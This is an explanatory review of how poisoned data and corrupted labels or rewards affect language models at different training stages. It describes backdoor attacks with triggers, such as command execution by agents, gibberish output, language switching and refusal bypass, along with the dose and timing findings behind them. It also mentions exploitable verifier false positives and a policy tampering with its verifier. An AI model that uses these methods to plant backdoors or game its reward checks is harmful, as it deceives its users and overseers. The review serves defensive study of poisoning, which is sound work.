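# Poisoned Data and Corrupted Feedback in Late-Stage Training

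## What counts as late training and as corrupted feedback?

A large language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers train it by showing it examples, measuring its errors and adjusting the weights slightly, many thousands of times. Corrupted feedback means training examples, preference labels or rewards that are wrong, whether by accident or by an attacker's design. A web page may contain a falsehood, a paid annotator may mark the worse of two answers as better, an automatic checker may pass a broken program, or an attacker may plant misleading text.

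The harm poisoned data does may depend on when in training the model is exposed to it. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) listed as open questions which stage of training is most vulnerable to poisoning and whether it matters if exposure comes early or late. Much evidence has appeared since then, but it is mixed.

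### From web text to a finished assistant

Pretraining comes first and uses nearly all the data. The model reads text and predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one). The text supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label anything. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model pretrained on 7.1 trillion tokens of web pages, mathematics and code. Anyone who can publish on the web can try to poison such a corpus, and *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. Many developers then add midtraining, which keeps the same objective but uses a smaller and better-chosen mixture of data. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), midtraining is meant less to teach new knowledge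 than to prepare the model for reinforcement learning.

Supervised fine-tuning turns this text predictor into an assistant by training it on conversations, where it learns to reproduce the responses. The mathematics hardly changes. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that both pretraining and fine-tuning raise the probability of the correct tokens given what came before.

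Researchers disagree about who could corrupt these conversations. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, regard post-training data as usually private and safe. Souly and colleagues point out that outside contractors often gather this data and that an attacker could be among them, though they add that few people have studied how practical this would be. Corrupted data could also spread through shared datasets. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the data for every stage of their model. Liu and colleagues took most of their fine-tuning conversations, all their preference data and all their reinforcement learning prompts from that release, so a flaw in the data they took would have reached their model too.

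Preference training uses preference pairs, which are two answers to the same prompt with a label marking the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second network, the reward model, to score answers in line with those labels. They then train the language model (the "policy") to earn high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the pairs, without a reward model. When crowdworkers supply the labels, a careless or hostile worker can corrupt them. Some newer recipes use no human judge. For Instella-MoE, each of the 150,000 pairs contains one answer from a model with 32 billion parameters and one from a model with 0.6 billion. The larger model's answer is automatically labeled better, so the label is wrong whenever the smaller model gave the better answer.

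Many current recipes finish with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The policy writes a group of answers to a prompt, and a verifier, which may be a program or another model, marks each one right or wrong. Under GRPO, the usual method, an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards (Gupta and Joshi, 2026, *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies). If two of eight answers pass, each passing answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6, and the update makes passing answers more likely and failing answers less likely. If all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Errors can enter the rewards through a wrong answer key, the software that extracts the final answer, the verifier itself, or a policy with enough access to tamper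 with the verifier.

### One update, in numbers

The loss measures how wrong the model is on an example. In pretraining, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes, and training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Training averages the gradients over a set of examples, called a batch, before each update to the weights. The learning rate scales the size of the update.

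Suppose a model has a single weight, which starts at 0, and trains on a batch of four examples whose ideal values for the weight are 8, 9, 11 and 12. The loss on each example is the squared distance between the weight and that example's ideal value. At the start the average gradient is −20, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the first update raises the weight by 2, and the average loss falls from 102.5 to 66.5. After twenty updates the weight is about 9.88, and the next update adds only about 0.02. The model has nearly reached convergence, the state in which the average update is close to zero because further training barely lowers the loss.

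The individual examples still have nonzero gradients, however. The example at 12 has a gradient of roughly −4, which would move the weight up, and the example at 8 has a gradient of about the same size in the opposite direction, so the two cancel. The average loss settles at 2.5 rather than zero.

Large models still have room to improve when pretraining ends. Instella-MoE's loss fell steeply at first, then slowly to about 1.7, which corresponds to a typical probability of 18% on the correct token. The loss was still falling when the run stopped.

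### Three meanings of "late"

"Late" can describe a model near convergence on one objective, a run near the end of its schedule, or the last stage of the pipeline. Instella-MoE has an example of each, and across its main stages these three senses are only loosely connected.

| Stage | Data | Peak learning rate | Course of the learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7.1 trillion tokens | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | Constant for most of the run, then falls to 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
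| Midtraining | About 100 billion tokens | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | Falls steadily |
| Supervised fine-tuning | About 2.9 million examples | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | Falls steadily |
| DPO | 150,000 pairs | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | Falls steadily |
| RLVR | 29,800 prompts | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | Constant |

As supervised fine-tuning neared convergence, the gains from the main data mixture levelled off. Liu and colleagues then ran a final phase on 512,000 examples, many of which they picked by diagnosing the model's remaining mistakes.

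Training can count as late when it is near the end of the schedule, which sets how the learning rate changes over a run. Developers usually let the rate fall towards the end. In *Alignment Pretraining*, for example, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added synthetic documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems to only the last 9%, or only the last 1%, of a base model's training. A model can reach the end of its schedule without having converged, as Instella-MoE did in pretraining.

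Instella-MoE's RLVR stage shows that a model can be late in the pipeline and still be at the very start of an objective. Only a short distillation step, in which the model learns from earlier versions of itself, follows RLVR. Yet the learning rate never falls during RLVR, and the policy enters the stage having barely begun to learn its new objective. The learning rate also rises and falls between stages. Supervised fine-tuning restarts at two and a half times the rate at which pretraining ended, DPO peaks at less than a thousandth of the fine-tuning rate, and the rate rises again in RLVR.

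### Mistakes, patterns and attacks

Corrupted feedback also comes in kinds that behave differently. Some errors are random, such as when a tired annotator occasionally clicks the wrong button. For verifiers, Gupta and Joshi define an error as random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right. Nothing else about the answer makes the error more likely, so the policy cannot learn to cause it.

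A systematic mistake follows a pattern. For example, a checker that compares strings of characters may reject "0.5" whenever the answer key has "1/2". This is a false negative, a right answer that the verifier rejects. A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and it is exploitable if the policy can learn to produce whatever triggers it. For instance, some language models acting as judges have approved a response that consisted of a single colon.

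Poisoning means that an attacker deliberately plants samples in the training data, often to create a backdoor, which is unwanted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the behaviour appears. Ordinary testing tends to miss a backdoor. For example, at the largest size that Hu and colleagues trained, poisoned models scored 58.5% on standard benchmarks, against 58.3% for a clean model.

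The differences matter because training averages over batches. Random mistakes push the model in different directions and partly cancel out, but an attacker can make every poisoned sample push it in the same direction.

### The hypothesis

The comparison holds the corrupted examples, their number and the learning rate fixed, and varies only the amount of clean training before them. The hypothesis is that the damage grows as the model approaches convergence on the clean data. The clean signal is the average push on the weights from correctly labelled or scored examples, and it fades as the model fits them. A wrong example still contradicts the model's predictions and may push on the weights as strongly as before.

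Stated this way, the hypothesis is only about convergence. Applying it to the end of a schedule also requires assuming that the smaller learning rate does not cancel the effect. The last stage of the pipeline needs a separate argument, because the clean signal can be strong again when a new objective begins. Read literally, the hypothesis implies that the opening steps of a new stage are comparatively safe.

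"Damage" also needs a definition, because there are at least three ways to measure it. Researchers can calculate what share of an update comes from the bad examples, test the finished model's behaviour (for instance, its attack success rate), or keep training on clean data and see how long the damage lasts. These measures do disagree in practice.

Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of a pretraining corpus so that an agent, a model whose output the computer executes as commands, would run an attacker's command on seeing a trigger. All later training was clean. Right after pretraining the attack rarely worked, because the model had not yet learned the conversation format of the test. After clean supervised fine-tuning it worked on 92.0% of prompts in the largest model, and after DPO and reinforcement learning on 92.7%. So the behaviour surfaced during a stage in which bad examples supplied none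 of the updates. (The figure is a generous one: a prompt counts if any of 32 attempts succeeds, and with a different kind of trigger the final rate was 10.5%.)

Backdoors with similar attack success rates can also differ in how well they persist. Souly and colleagues mixed poison into training in several patterns, all of which brought the attack success rate close to 100%, and then continued training on clean data. The backdoors faded at different speeds. One dropped faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps, so a single number can't fully describe persistence.

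Tice and colleagues found that adding documents about misbehaving AI throughout base training raised the rate at which the model picked the misaligned of two options from 45% to 51%. After both models went through the same clean post-training, the one trained on those documents picked the misaligned option less often than the baseline, so measuring only the base models would have led to the opposite conclusion.

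### Two rival views

Some researchers hold that early training matters most. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short reflections on a written set of values into pretraining text, from the first token for one model and only in the closing phase for another. Both models learned from the same tokens overall. The model that saw the reflections from the start followed the values more faithfully. It also chose the risky option less often in unfamiliar moral dilemmas, by about 4 points in a smaller pair of models and 19 in a larger pair. The model that saw them only late was at least as good at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into harmful answers. The reflections were good examples rather than corrupted ones, so the study suggests only by analogy that early poisoning might also have deeper effects.

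*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes that data seen early forms specialised features that later training leaves alone, while data seen only late changes features that many tasks share, and further fine-tuning easily overwrites those shared features. If so, late poison might take effect and then be overwritten. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) studies something closer to corrupted data by training small image classifiers on randomly labelled pictures. Early exposure to such pictures changes how well a network can fit later data, although large networks are harmed less. The effect of timing is not uniform, though. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), introducing safety data midway gave the safest models under ordinary use, while introducing it early worked better with a decoding method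 that steers towards safe answers.

The other rival view is that timing hardly matters. Souly and colleagues found that an attack's success depends mostly on the number of poisoned samples, and 250 documents were enough at every model size they tried. They also introduced the same poison at three points in one model's pretraining, the last just before the end, while keeping the learning rate the same. Each time, the model learned the backdoor after about four batches. If models became easier to poison as they neared convergence, it should have learned the backdoor soonest at the last point. But the earliest point was already a quarter of the way through training, so the test leaves out the period when the clean signal probably fades fastest.

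## How can a few bad examples dominate the updates once most good ones are learned?

The earlier model with a single weight had four training examples, with ideal values of 8, 9, 11 and 12. Suppose that one example in every hundred is instead bad and has an ideal value of −90. At the start, with the weight at 0, the good examples have an average gradient of −20. They make up 99% of the data, so they contribute −19.8 to the overall average and push the weight up. The bad examples have a gradient of 180, so they contribute 1.8 and push it down. If we add up the sizes of the two pushes, the bad examples supply about 8% of the total.

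Training settles at 9 instead of 10. At 9, the good examples contribute −1.98 and the bad ones 1.98, so each side supplies half of the total magnitude. The bad examples' contribution has barely grown, but the good examples' contribution has fallen to a tenth of its original size.

The same thing happens with any fraction of bad data. If that fraction is e, the average gradient is

(1 − e) × clean gradient + e × bad gradient.

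Training stops moving the weights when the two terms in this sum cancel, however small e is. With a smaller e, the clean gradient has to shrink further before that happens.

This equality holds for any way of dividing the data, so a half share of the push is not evidence of harm. If you split a flawless corpus into documents with an odd and an even number of words, the contributions of the two groups also cancel at the minimum. The harm depends on how far the bad examples have moved the resting point. For small e, that distance is roughly e times the bad gradient, divided by the curvature of the clean loss, which is the rate at which the clean gradient grows as the weight leaves its best value. A small fraction of bad data therefore hardly moves the weight where the curvature is high, but can move it a long way where the curvature is close to zero.

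### One flipped label in a hundred

Preference labels are a more realistic case. Suppose a model scores both answers in a preference pair, and let the margin m be the better answer's score minus the worse one's. The logistic function, σ(m) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)), turns the margin into the probability the model assigns to the better answer. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to whichever answer the label favours.

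Differentiating this loss gives the push on the margin. A correct label pushes the margin up with strength σ(−m), the probability the model still gives to the worse answer, and a flipped label pushes it down with strength σ(m). If 1% of the labels are flipped, correct labels contribute a push of 0.99 × σ(−m) and flipped labels contribute 0.01 × σ(m).

| Margin | Probability of the better answer | Clean push | Flipped push | Flipped share of total push |
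|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.495 | 0.005 | 1% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.118 | 0.009 | 7% |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 0.010 | 36% |
| 4.6 | 99% | 0.010 | 0.010 | 50% |

Almost all of this change comes from the clean examples, whose push falls fiftyfold between the first row and the last, while the flipped push only doubles. At a fixed learning rate, a flipped label that arrives at convergence therefore moves the margin about twice as far as one that arrives at the start. This increase is much smaller than the rise from 1% to 50% suggests.

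The flipped labels also do little damage here. Without them the margin would keep rising indefinitely, but with 1% of the labels flipped it stops at 4.6, where the model gives the better answer a probability of 99%, the same as the share of labels that favour it. In general the margin settles at ln((1 − e)/e), where e is the fraction of labels flipped. That is 2.2 with 10% flipped and 0.4 with 40%, and it reaches zero only when half the labels are wrong. As long as all the pairs are alike, a minority of flipped labels can limit the model's confidence but can't reverse its preference.

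Direct preference optimisation weights its examples in the same way. The score for an answer is a constant, β, times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for that answer and a reference model's. The reference model is usually a frozen copy of the policy from the start of the stage. The loss is again −log σ(m), so the gradient has strength β × σ(−m) for a correct label and β × σ(m) for a flipped one, and β cancels in the ratio of the two.

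In DPO, though, the margin measures how far the policy has moved towards the better answer since the stage began, so a policy with a positive margin may still favour the worse one. Every margin starts at zero because the policy starts out identical to the reference model. DPO therefore begins in the top row of the table, even though it comes near the end of the pipeline, and a short run may never get far down the table. For example, a run that stopped at an average margin of 1 would end with flipped labels supplying less than 3% of the push.

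### Where clean data do not push back

The worked example assumes that the flipped labels fall on the same kinds of pairs as the correct ones, but an attacker has good reason to avoid that. Suppose the model has a second weight, w, that changes the margin only when the input contains a trigger, so the margin on triggered inputs is m + w. If every triggered pair has a flipped label, 1% of the data pushes w down and nothing pushes it up. Once w has fallen far enough to make m + w negative, the model prefers the worse answer whenever the trigger is present, though it still prefers the better one on ordinary pairs.

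The formula for the resting point still works if e is now the share of bad labels among triggered inputs, which can be very high even when the share in the whole dataset is tiny. If the trigger also occurs by chance in 0.1% of the clean pairs, about 91% of the triggered pairs have bad labels, and the model ends up giving the worse answer a probability of about 91% on those inputs.

Being close to convergence does not make this backdoor easier to install. The push on w is only about twice as strong at a margin of 4.6 as at zero, but at 4.6 it must also undo a large margin before the preference reverses. If convergence helps the attacker, it is more likely to do so by making the backdoor persist.

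Some of the clearest evidence comes from federated learning, where many participants train copies of a shared model on their own data and a server averages their changes. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) planted backdoors in an image classifier and a word predictor and tracked how quickly honest training erased them. Triggers made of common phrases tended to fade sooner than unusual ones. In the classifier, a backdoor for cars in front of striped walls worked better than one for green cars, and the researchers suspected this was because green cars were closer to the honest participants' pictures. About 94% of the word predictor's weights were embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words, and honest participants updated only the embeddings of words in their own data. Rare triggers may have lasted longer because few participants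 changed the weights that stored them.

A minority of bad examples can also change the outcome through memorisation. A large network can adjust its answer to one training example while barely changing its answers to others, so a wrong label may act on weights where no clean example opposes it. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) proved in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* that memorisation happens even in a linear classifier, which sorts points into two clusters and is trained with some random labels. Each example's gradient is the example multiplied by the gap between the predicted probability and the label.

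At first these gaps are similar for all examples, so the correctly labelled majority sets the direction, and the classifier improves even on the mislabelled examples. As it improves, the gaps shrink on clean examples and grow on mislabelled ones. Eventually the wrong labels dominate the gradient and the classifier memorises them all. This is very close to the hypothesis on a small scale, but the proof assumes almost as many dimensions as examples, which gives the classifier ample capacity to memorise.

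Liu and colleagues saw the same sequence when they trained a ResNet-34, an image-recognition network, on small photographs with 40% of the labels randomised. Their remedy, early-learning regularisation, adds a term to the loss that pulls the network's predictions towards a running average of its earlier ones. This keeps the contribution of clean examples to the updates large after the network has learned them, and counteracts the contribution of mislabelled ones. Test accuracy rose from 81.9% to 89.2% at 40% noise, and from 53.8% to 73.9% at 80%.

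The gain suggests that the imbalance between the two pushes does harm. But the remedy changes both pushes, so we can't tell how much of the harm comes from the fading clean signal. The noise levels were also very high, and at 10%, the lowest level simulated, the remedy added less than three points. The network was trained on every photograph many times, whereas a language model trains on most of its pretraining text only once or a few times, so it has less opportunity to memorise a particular error. Fine-tuning on a small dataset over several passes is closer to the experiment.

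Some attacks do not rely on high-loss examples. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, studied attacks that slightly alter correctly labelled pictures so that a network misclassifies one chosen test picture. When a network was trained from scratch, just 8% of the poisoned pictures were enough for the attack to succeed, and without them it failed. These pictures did not have the highest loss, and discarding high-loss pictures during training mostly removed clean ones. They were effective because their gradients closely matched the gradient the chosen picture would have had with the attacker's label.

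In another attack, on a network where training changed only the last layer, about 90% of the poisoned pictures mattered. Yang and colleagues explain that the attacker has far fewer dimensions to match in this case. The balance-of-pushes argument is about the size of a bad example's gradient, but these results show that its direction can matter at least as much.

### Honest updates that cancel

Bagdasaryan and colleagues also made the convergence argument explicitly. Early in federated training, the honest updates have a lot in common because every participant's data contain the same frequent words or basic shapes. Their sum is large and overwrites whatever an attacker has added. Near convergence, the model has already learned these shared features, so each honest update mostly reflects the quirks of one participant's data. These quirks largely cancel in the average, which leaves less to overwrite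 the attacker's changes.

To test this, they planted the same backdoor in the word predictor at different points in a run of 10,000 rounds. Backdoors from the very early rounds soon disappeared, while those planted after round 1,000 tended to last a long time. This is a better test than most because it measures how long each backdoor survived after its own injection, so later backdoors don't look more durable just because they are more recent. The result supports the idea that convergence makes backdoors durable, but the change came within the first tenth of the run, which is not late in training. The result is also compatible with Souly and colleagues' finding that timing made no difference, since they may have made all their injections after any such change.

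Participants in federated learning send changes to the weights, and the attack depended on amplifying those changes so that they would survive the averaging. When the attacker trained on poisoned data and sent an ordinary update, averaging cancelled most of its effect and the model quickly forgot the rest. In the word-prediction task, 8 participants out of 80,000 using amplified updates achieved as much as 400 who only poisoned their data. Someone who poisons a pretraining corpus cannot amplify updates this way, so each poisoned document contributes no more than its share of the batch.

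Contrary to this assumption, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) reported in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* that the honest updates did not cancel in their experiments, and they used an adjustable amplification factor instead of the one the theory prescribes. They mention this only in passing, while setting up an attack to defend against, but it isn't surprising, because even at convergence the updates from a hundred participants are a random sample. If the updates are independent, their sum is about ten times the size of a single update, and only their average is small.

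Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning*, measured the sizes of honest and poisoned updates while training an image classifier with 100 participants, ten of them in each round. The honest updates shrank towards zero as training went on, while the poisoned ones stayed about the same size and were consistently larger. This is direct evidence for the first half of the hypothesis, that the clean signal fades and the corrupted one does not.

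Wei and colleagues' evidence on damage is weaker. In a run of 200 rounds, poisoning the last 60 hurt the final model more than poisoning the first 120. However, the model poisoned early then had 80 clean rounds in which to recover, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of convergence from that of recency. Wei and colleagues attribute the result to forgetting. The attackers were also not a small minority, since each update had a 60% to 90% chance of coming from one of them. Poisoning that began too close to the end did little harm because it needed several rounds to take effect.

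### When the gradient is smaller than its noise

Related theory tries to guarantee that training will work even if some participants, called Byzantine, send arbitrary gradients. The usual defence is to replace the server's plain average of the gradients with a rule that limits the influence of outliers, such as a median.

*Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (2021) gives the standard condition for such a rule to work. The standard deviation of the honest gradients must be smaller than a constant times the length of the true gradient. The constant depends on the rule and on how many participants are malicious. The server can't reliably tell a malicious gradient from an honest one if it lies within the normal spread. If that spread is narrow compared with the true gradient, anything inside it still points roughly the right way, but if it is wider, an attacker can send a gradient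 that points backwards and still falls within it.

The condition becomes very hard to meet near convergence. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) notes that if the average gradient goes to zero, the condition requires the variance of the honest gradients to go to zero too. The variance usually stays above zero. In the single-weight model without bad data, the gradients of the four examples have a standard deviation of about 3.2 at every value of the weight, while their average falls from 20 at the start to about 0.2 after twenty updates. If the constant were 1, the condition would hold at first and fail from the ninth update onwards. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) compared the actual ratio with the limits for two such rules, but only over the first 100 steps of training, when gradients are usually largest.

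The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an attack may fail even when the condition is not met. Later proofs use momentum, which averages each participant's recent gradients and so removes much of the noise. Some error remains. In *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022), it grows in proportion to the malicious share of participants for nearly all the rules considered. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (2026) derives an error floor that further training cannot remove. The floor depends on the malicious share and on how much the honest participants' data differ. The guarantees are therefore stronger for early progress toward a good model than for the final improvements.

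This theory is only suggestive for language models. A malicious participant can send any gradient, while a poisoned document has to act through the gradient the model computes from it. Developers of language models also normally average gradients over the batch without discounting outliers.

### How the noise grows during training

The gradient noise scale measures how small the clean signal is relative to the variation between examples. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) defines its simple form as the variance of the individual gradients, summed over all the weights, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. If a batch has as many examples as the noise scale, the typical error in its gradient is as large as the gradient itself. The noise scale should rise during training, because the average gradient shrinks while the variance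 stays roughly constant. In the single-weight model, it rises from 0.025 at the start to about 190 after twenty updates.

Most of the variation behind a high noise scale comes from ordinary differences between examples, so a high noise scale does not by itself mean that the data are bad. It matters because poison accumulates faster than noise over many updates. Suppose individual gradients have a spread of 1 in some direction, each batch has 1,000 examples, and 1% of them are poisoned and push by 1 in that direction. In one update, the noise is about 0.03 and the poison contributes 0.01. After ten updates, both are about 0.1. After 1,000 updates, the noise is about 1 and the poison is 10, provided that gradients from clean examples have not counteracted it. An attacker can therefore determine where the weights end up even if the poison is undetectable in any single batch.

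McCandlish and colleagues found that the noise scale rose in practice, typically by a factor of ten or more over a run. For a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it went from 2,000 to 100,000 in the main phase and then to hundreds of thousands or millions near the end. But the steep rise at the end is partly due to the training schedule, which cut the learning rate three times during that run, because lowering the learning rate also raises the measured noise scale.

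Reinforcement learning seems to show a similar pattern. Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, calculated the equivalent ratio for a basic reinforcement learning method on control problems simple enough for exact formulas. The ratio typically rose as the policy approached an optimum, and in some cases it grew without limit, which can make training unstable. The result may not carry over directly to language models trained with GRPO, because the models are far more complicated than these systems and GRPO rescales the rewards within each group.

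Language model pretraining shows a different pattern. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size of two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. This is the largest batch size that doesn't reduce how much a model learns from a given amount of text, and in theory it should match the noise scale. At a series of checkpoints, they trained on 2 billion tokens with each of several batch sizes and compared the losses. The critical batch size was near zero at the start, rose quickly, and then levelled off at around 4,000 documents.

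They also calculated the noise scale. It was several orders of magnitude lower than the critical batch size, and in the 7-billion-parameter model it followed a different trend. The theory linking the two assumes plain gradient descent, but developers normally train language models with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately. *Adaptive Batch Sizes Using Non-Euclidean Gradient Noise Scales* (2026) identifies the same mismatch and proposes other measures for such optimisers. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) treats the simple noise scale as a useful intuition rather than an exact estimate.

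The assumption of constant variance may be wrong as well. Fazla, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?*, found that gradient variance in three language models grew with the weights' distance from their starting values, and grew more steeply in the larger models. If so, noise could exceed the clean signal while that signal was still strong. However, they moved the weights in random directions without training the models, so real training might behave differently. A batch-size schedule based on the finding did reach a lower final loss than either a small or a large fixed batch.

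Measurements on language models consistently show the clean signal weakening relative to the noise early in pretraining, but what happens near the end is uncertain. If the critical batch size is the better guide, most of the weakening happens fairly early, and the ratio of signal to noise then stays roughly steady because the loss is still falling and the clean signal never gets close to zero. A model halfway through pretraining would then be about as vulnerable to poison as one near the end.

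## Does poisoned text do more harm when the model sees it late?

Late poison could do more harm for two reasons. The model might learn it more easily because the clean signal that opposes it has faded, or forget less of it because little clean training follows. Testing only the finished model can't separate these effects. The model has nine tenths of the run to forget poison from the first tenth, but no time to forget poison from the last batch, so the late attack can do more harm even if the model learned both equally well. Stronger evidence for the hypothesis about convergence would show that a model near convergence learns the same poison faster, or retains it longer through the same amount of clean training.

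### Counting documents instead of percentages

If clean data counteracts poison, adding more of it should weaken an attack. Souly and colleagues tested this by pretraining 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text, and they ran each setup with three random seeds.

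The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the output's perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, and the increase passed 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on over twenty times as much clean text.

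The trigger weight in the previous section suggests why the effect of poisoning could depend on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data. Clean documents without the trigger don't change that weight, so its total movement depends on how many poisoned documents the model has seen. The share would matter only if clean documents often contained the trigger. Real networks do not separate their weights so neatly, and clean text probably weakens a backdoor somewhat. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra dilution by clean text.

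These runs allow a rough comparison of timing. A model given 500 poisoned documents has trained on 250 of them by the halfway point, while a model given 250 reaches that number only at the end. Attack success tracked the number of poisoned documents trained on so far, most consistently in the larger models, so 250 documents in the first half had about the same effect as 250 spread over the full run. The comparison is rough because the poison was also twice as dense in the 500-document runs.

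In a smaller set of experiments, Souly and colleagues tested whether it matters how poisoned samples are distributed across batches. They resumed the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published checkpoints, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned samples in a batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and put poison into every batch, every second batch or every fifth. The frequency of poisoned batches made little difference, but when each one held a larger share of poison, the model needed more poisoned samples in total. They guess that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poison, so a hundred samples in one update teach it less than a hundred samples spread over a hundred updates. In a realistic pretraining attack, poisoned documents would rarely share a batch, so the number of documents would be nearly the same as the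 number of poisoned updates.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, using datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 samples. According to the formula they fitted to the results, a hundredfold increase in the data raises the number of poisoned samples needed for a given success rate by only about three. They warn that many other formulas would fit equally well. GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, learned the language switch with 50 to 90 poisoned samples at all three dataset sizes tested.

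Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers written by another copy of the model that had been told to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, but every prompt requesting a list mentioned the name Michael. The trained model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists, whose prompts mentioned other names or no name, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Extra training steps do not explain the change, since training on the poisoned lists alone for just as long had no effect.

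Clarke and colleagues explain that when every example contains both the task and the name, the data doesn't show which one goes with German, and training ties German mostly to the task. The ordinary lists rule out the task, which leaves the name. The clean data must resemble the poisoned data for this to work, and unrelated instruction data weakened the effect. The attack also still needs enough poisoned examples. In a similar experiment on the model Gemma-3-4b-it, 600 poisoned examples among about 20,000 clean ones changed the model's persona in 77% of responses to the trigger, but 100 poisoned examples in a dataset of the same size changed it in only 8%.

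Repeating poisoned samples can have the same effect as adding more of them. On-policy distillation trains a student model on its own answers, with a teacher model's probabilities as the target. In *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (2026), a student with 3 billion parameters trained repeatedly on a dataset in which 10 samples, or 1%, were poisoned. The attack success rate was near zero after 8 passes through the data and about 67% after 16. For a student with 7 billion parameters, the rate reached 27%, with most of the rise in the last two passes. This pattern fits the hypothesis that models are more vulnerable late in training, since the clean signal had time to fade as the student converged. But by pass 16 the student had also processed poisoned samples 160 times, up from 80 at pass 8, so repetition alone could explain the result.

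### Is late poison easier to learn?

To separate the effect of how much poisoned text a model sees from the effect of when it sees it, an experiment has to give models the same amount at different points in training. Souly and colleagues did this in the test mentioned earlier. They took checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B from after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 pretraining batches, and trained each on ten batches of poison at the lowest learning rate in the original schedule. The backdoor took hold after about four batches each time.

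The result counts against the idea that a network's weights become easier to rewrite as pretraining goes on. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the fading clean signal, because every sequence in those ten batches carried poison, which left no clean signal to compete with it. The dose was also too large to reveal a difference of a few dozen samples between checkpoints, since each batch held 1,024 sequences and four batches came to about 4,000. A sharper test would mix a small dose into clean batches at each checkpoint and track how the attack success rate rises.

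The fine-tuning experiments used much smaller doses. In different runs, Souly and colleagues spread the poisoned samples evenly, put them all at the start or put them all at the end, keeping the learning rate constant. Each poisoned sample was matched with one in which the model refused a harmful request without the trigger, and these refusals were placed in the same part of the run as the poison. The rest of the data was harmless instructions, and each run had a total of 1,000 or 10,000 samples.

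An even spread worked best. Poison at the end did about as well with 100 or more samples, but 20 were too few. The researchers describe poison at the beginning in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In the text they write that 20 samples are enough at the start of fine-tuning, though not at the end. In the captions to their graphs they call poison at the beginning "mostly ineffective". The likeliest explanation is that the two remarks concern different doses:

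| Position of the poison | 20 samples | 100 samples or more |
|---|---|---|
| All first | Some of the backdoor survives | Still mostly ineffective by the end |
| All last | Too few to install it | About as effective as an even spread |

On this reading, "enough" means that a weak backdoor survives the later clean fine-tuning, not that the attack works reliably. The text supports this, stating that the later fine-tuning does not completely remove a backdoor learned from 20 samples. According to another caption, the early backdoor fades almost to zero, whatever the dose, once the clean fine-tuning reaches 100,000 samples.

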